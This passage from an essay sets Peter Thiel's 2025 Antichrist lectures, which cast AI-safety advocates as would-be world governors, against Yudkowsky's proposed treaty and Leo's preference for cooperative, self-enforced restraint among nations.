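
Christian teaching can also support the opposite policy. In September and October 2025, the investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, gains power over the world before it ends. Thiel had been an important early funder of Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. The lectures were meant to be off the record, but newspapers obtained recordings and notes.

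Thiel starts from the same dangers as Yudkowsky. People can now imagine ending the world with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. He thinks fear of this will lead them to accept a world government that promises to keep them safe, and he cites Paul's warning to the Thessalonians that sudden destruction comes when people say "peace and safety". A government with the power to stop dangerous science everywhere could control everything else as well. He said that people in an earlier century might have imagined the Antichrist as a mad scientist, but that today it would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

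More made the same argument against Yudkowsky's treaty without appealing to the Bible, and Bostrom has similar fears about an international ban. Those fears are reasonable, and one can weigh them against the danger of extinction. Thiel's theology makes them harder to weigh. If the Antichrist will come promising safety, then the more sensible a safety proposal sounds, the more suspicious a believer ought to be, and no improvement to the proposal could reassure him. Yet many agreements have restrained a technology without creating a world government, including the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

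Thiel also has a financial stake in the matter, since he co-founded the data company Palantir and has invested in AI. That doesn't make him wrong, and he has been interested in the Antichrist for many years.

Thiel does more than restate transhumanism in religious language. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated for some time before saying that he would. He added that, from a Christian point of view, transhumanism does not go far enough, because it changes the body and leaves the soul alone. Leo could agree with that remark, but he draws a different lesson from it. Thiel wants people to transform both their bodies and their souls, while Leo thinks the transformation of the soul shows what is wrong with making a project of transforming the body.

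Thiel and Leo both fear one power ruling everyone. Thiel expects it to be a government that restrains technology, while Leo sees the beginnings of it in the companies that build technology. Leo wants more diplomacy and stronger international cooperation, which Thiel expects to lead to the government he fears. But in Leo's story of Jerusalem, Nehemiah has the king's permission to build the wall and leaves each family in charge of its own section. A similar agreement, in which each country restrained its own companies and let other countries check, would be much less like the government Thiel fears, though it would hold only as long as every country complied.
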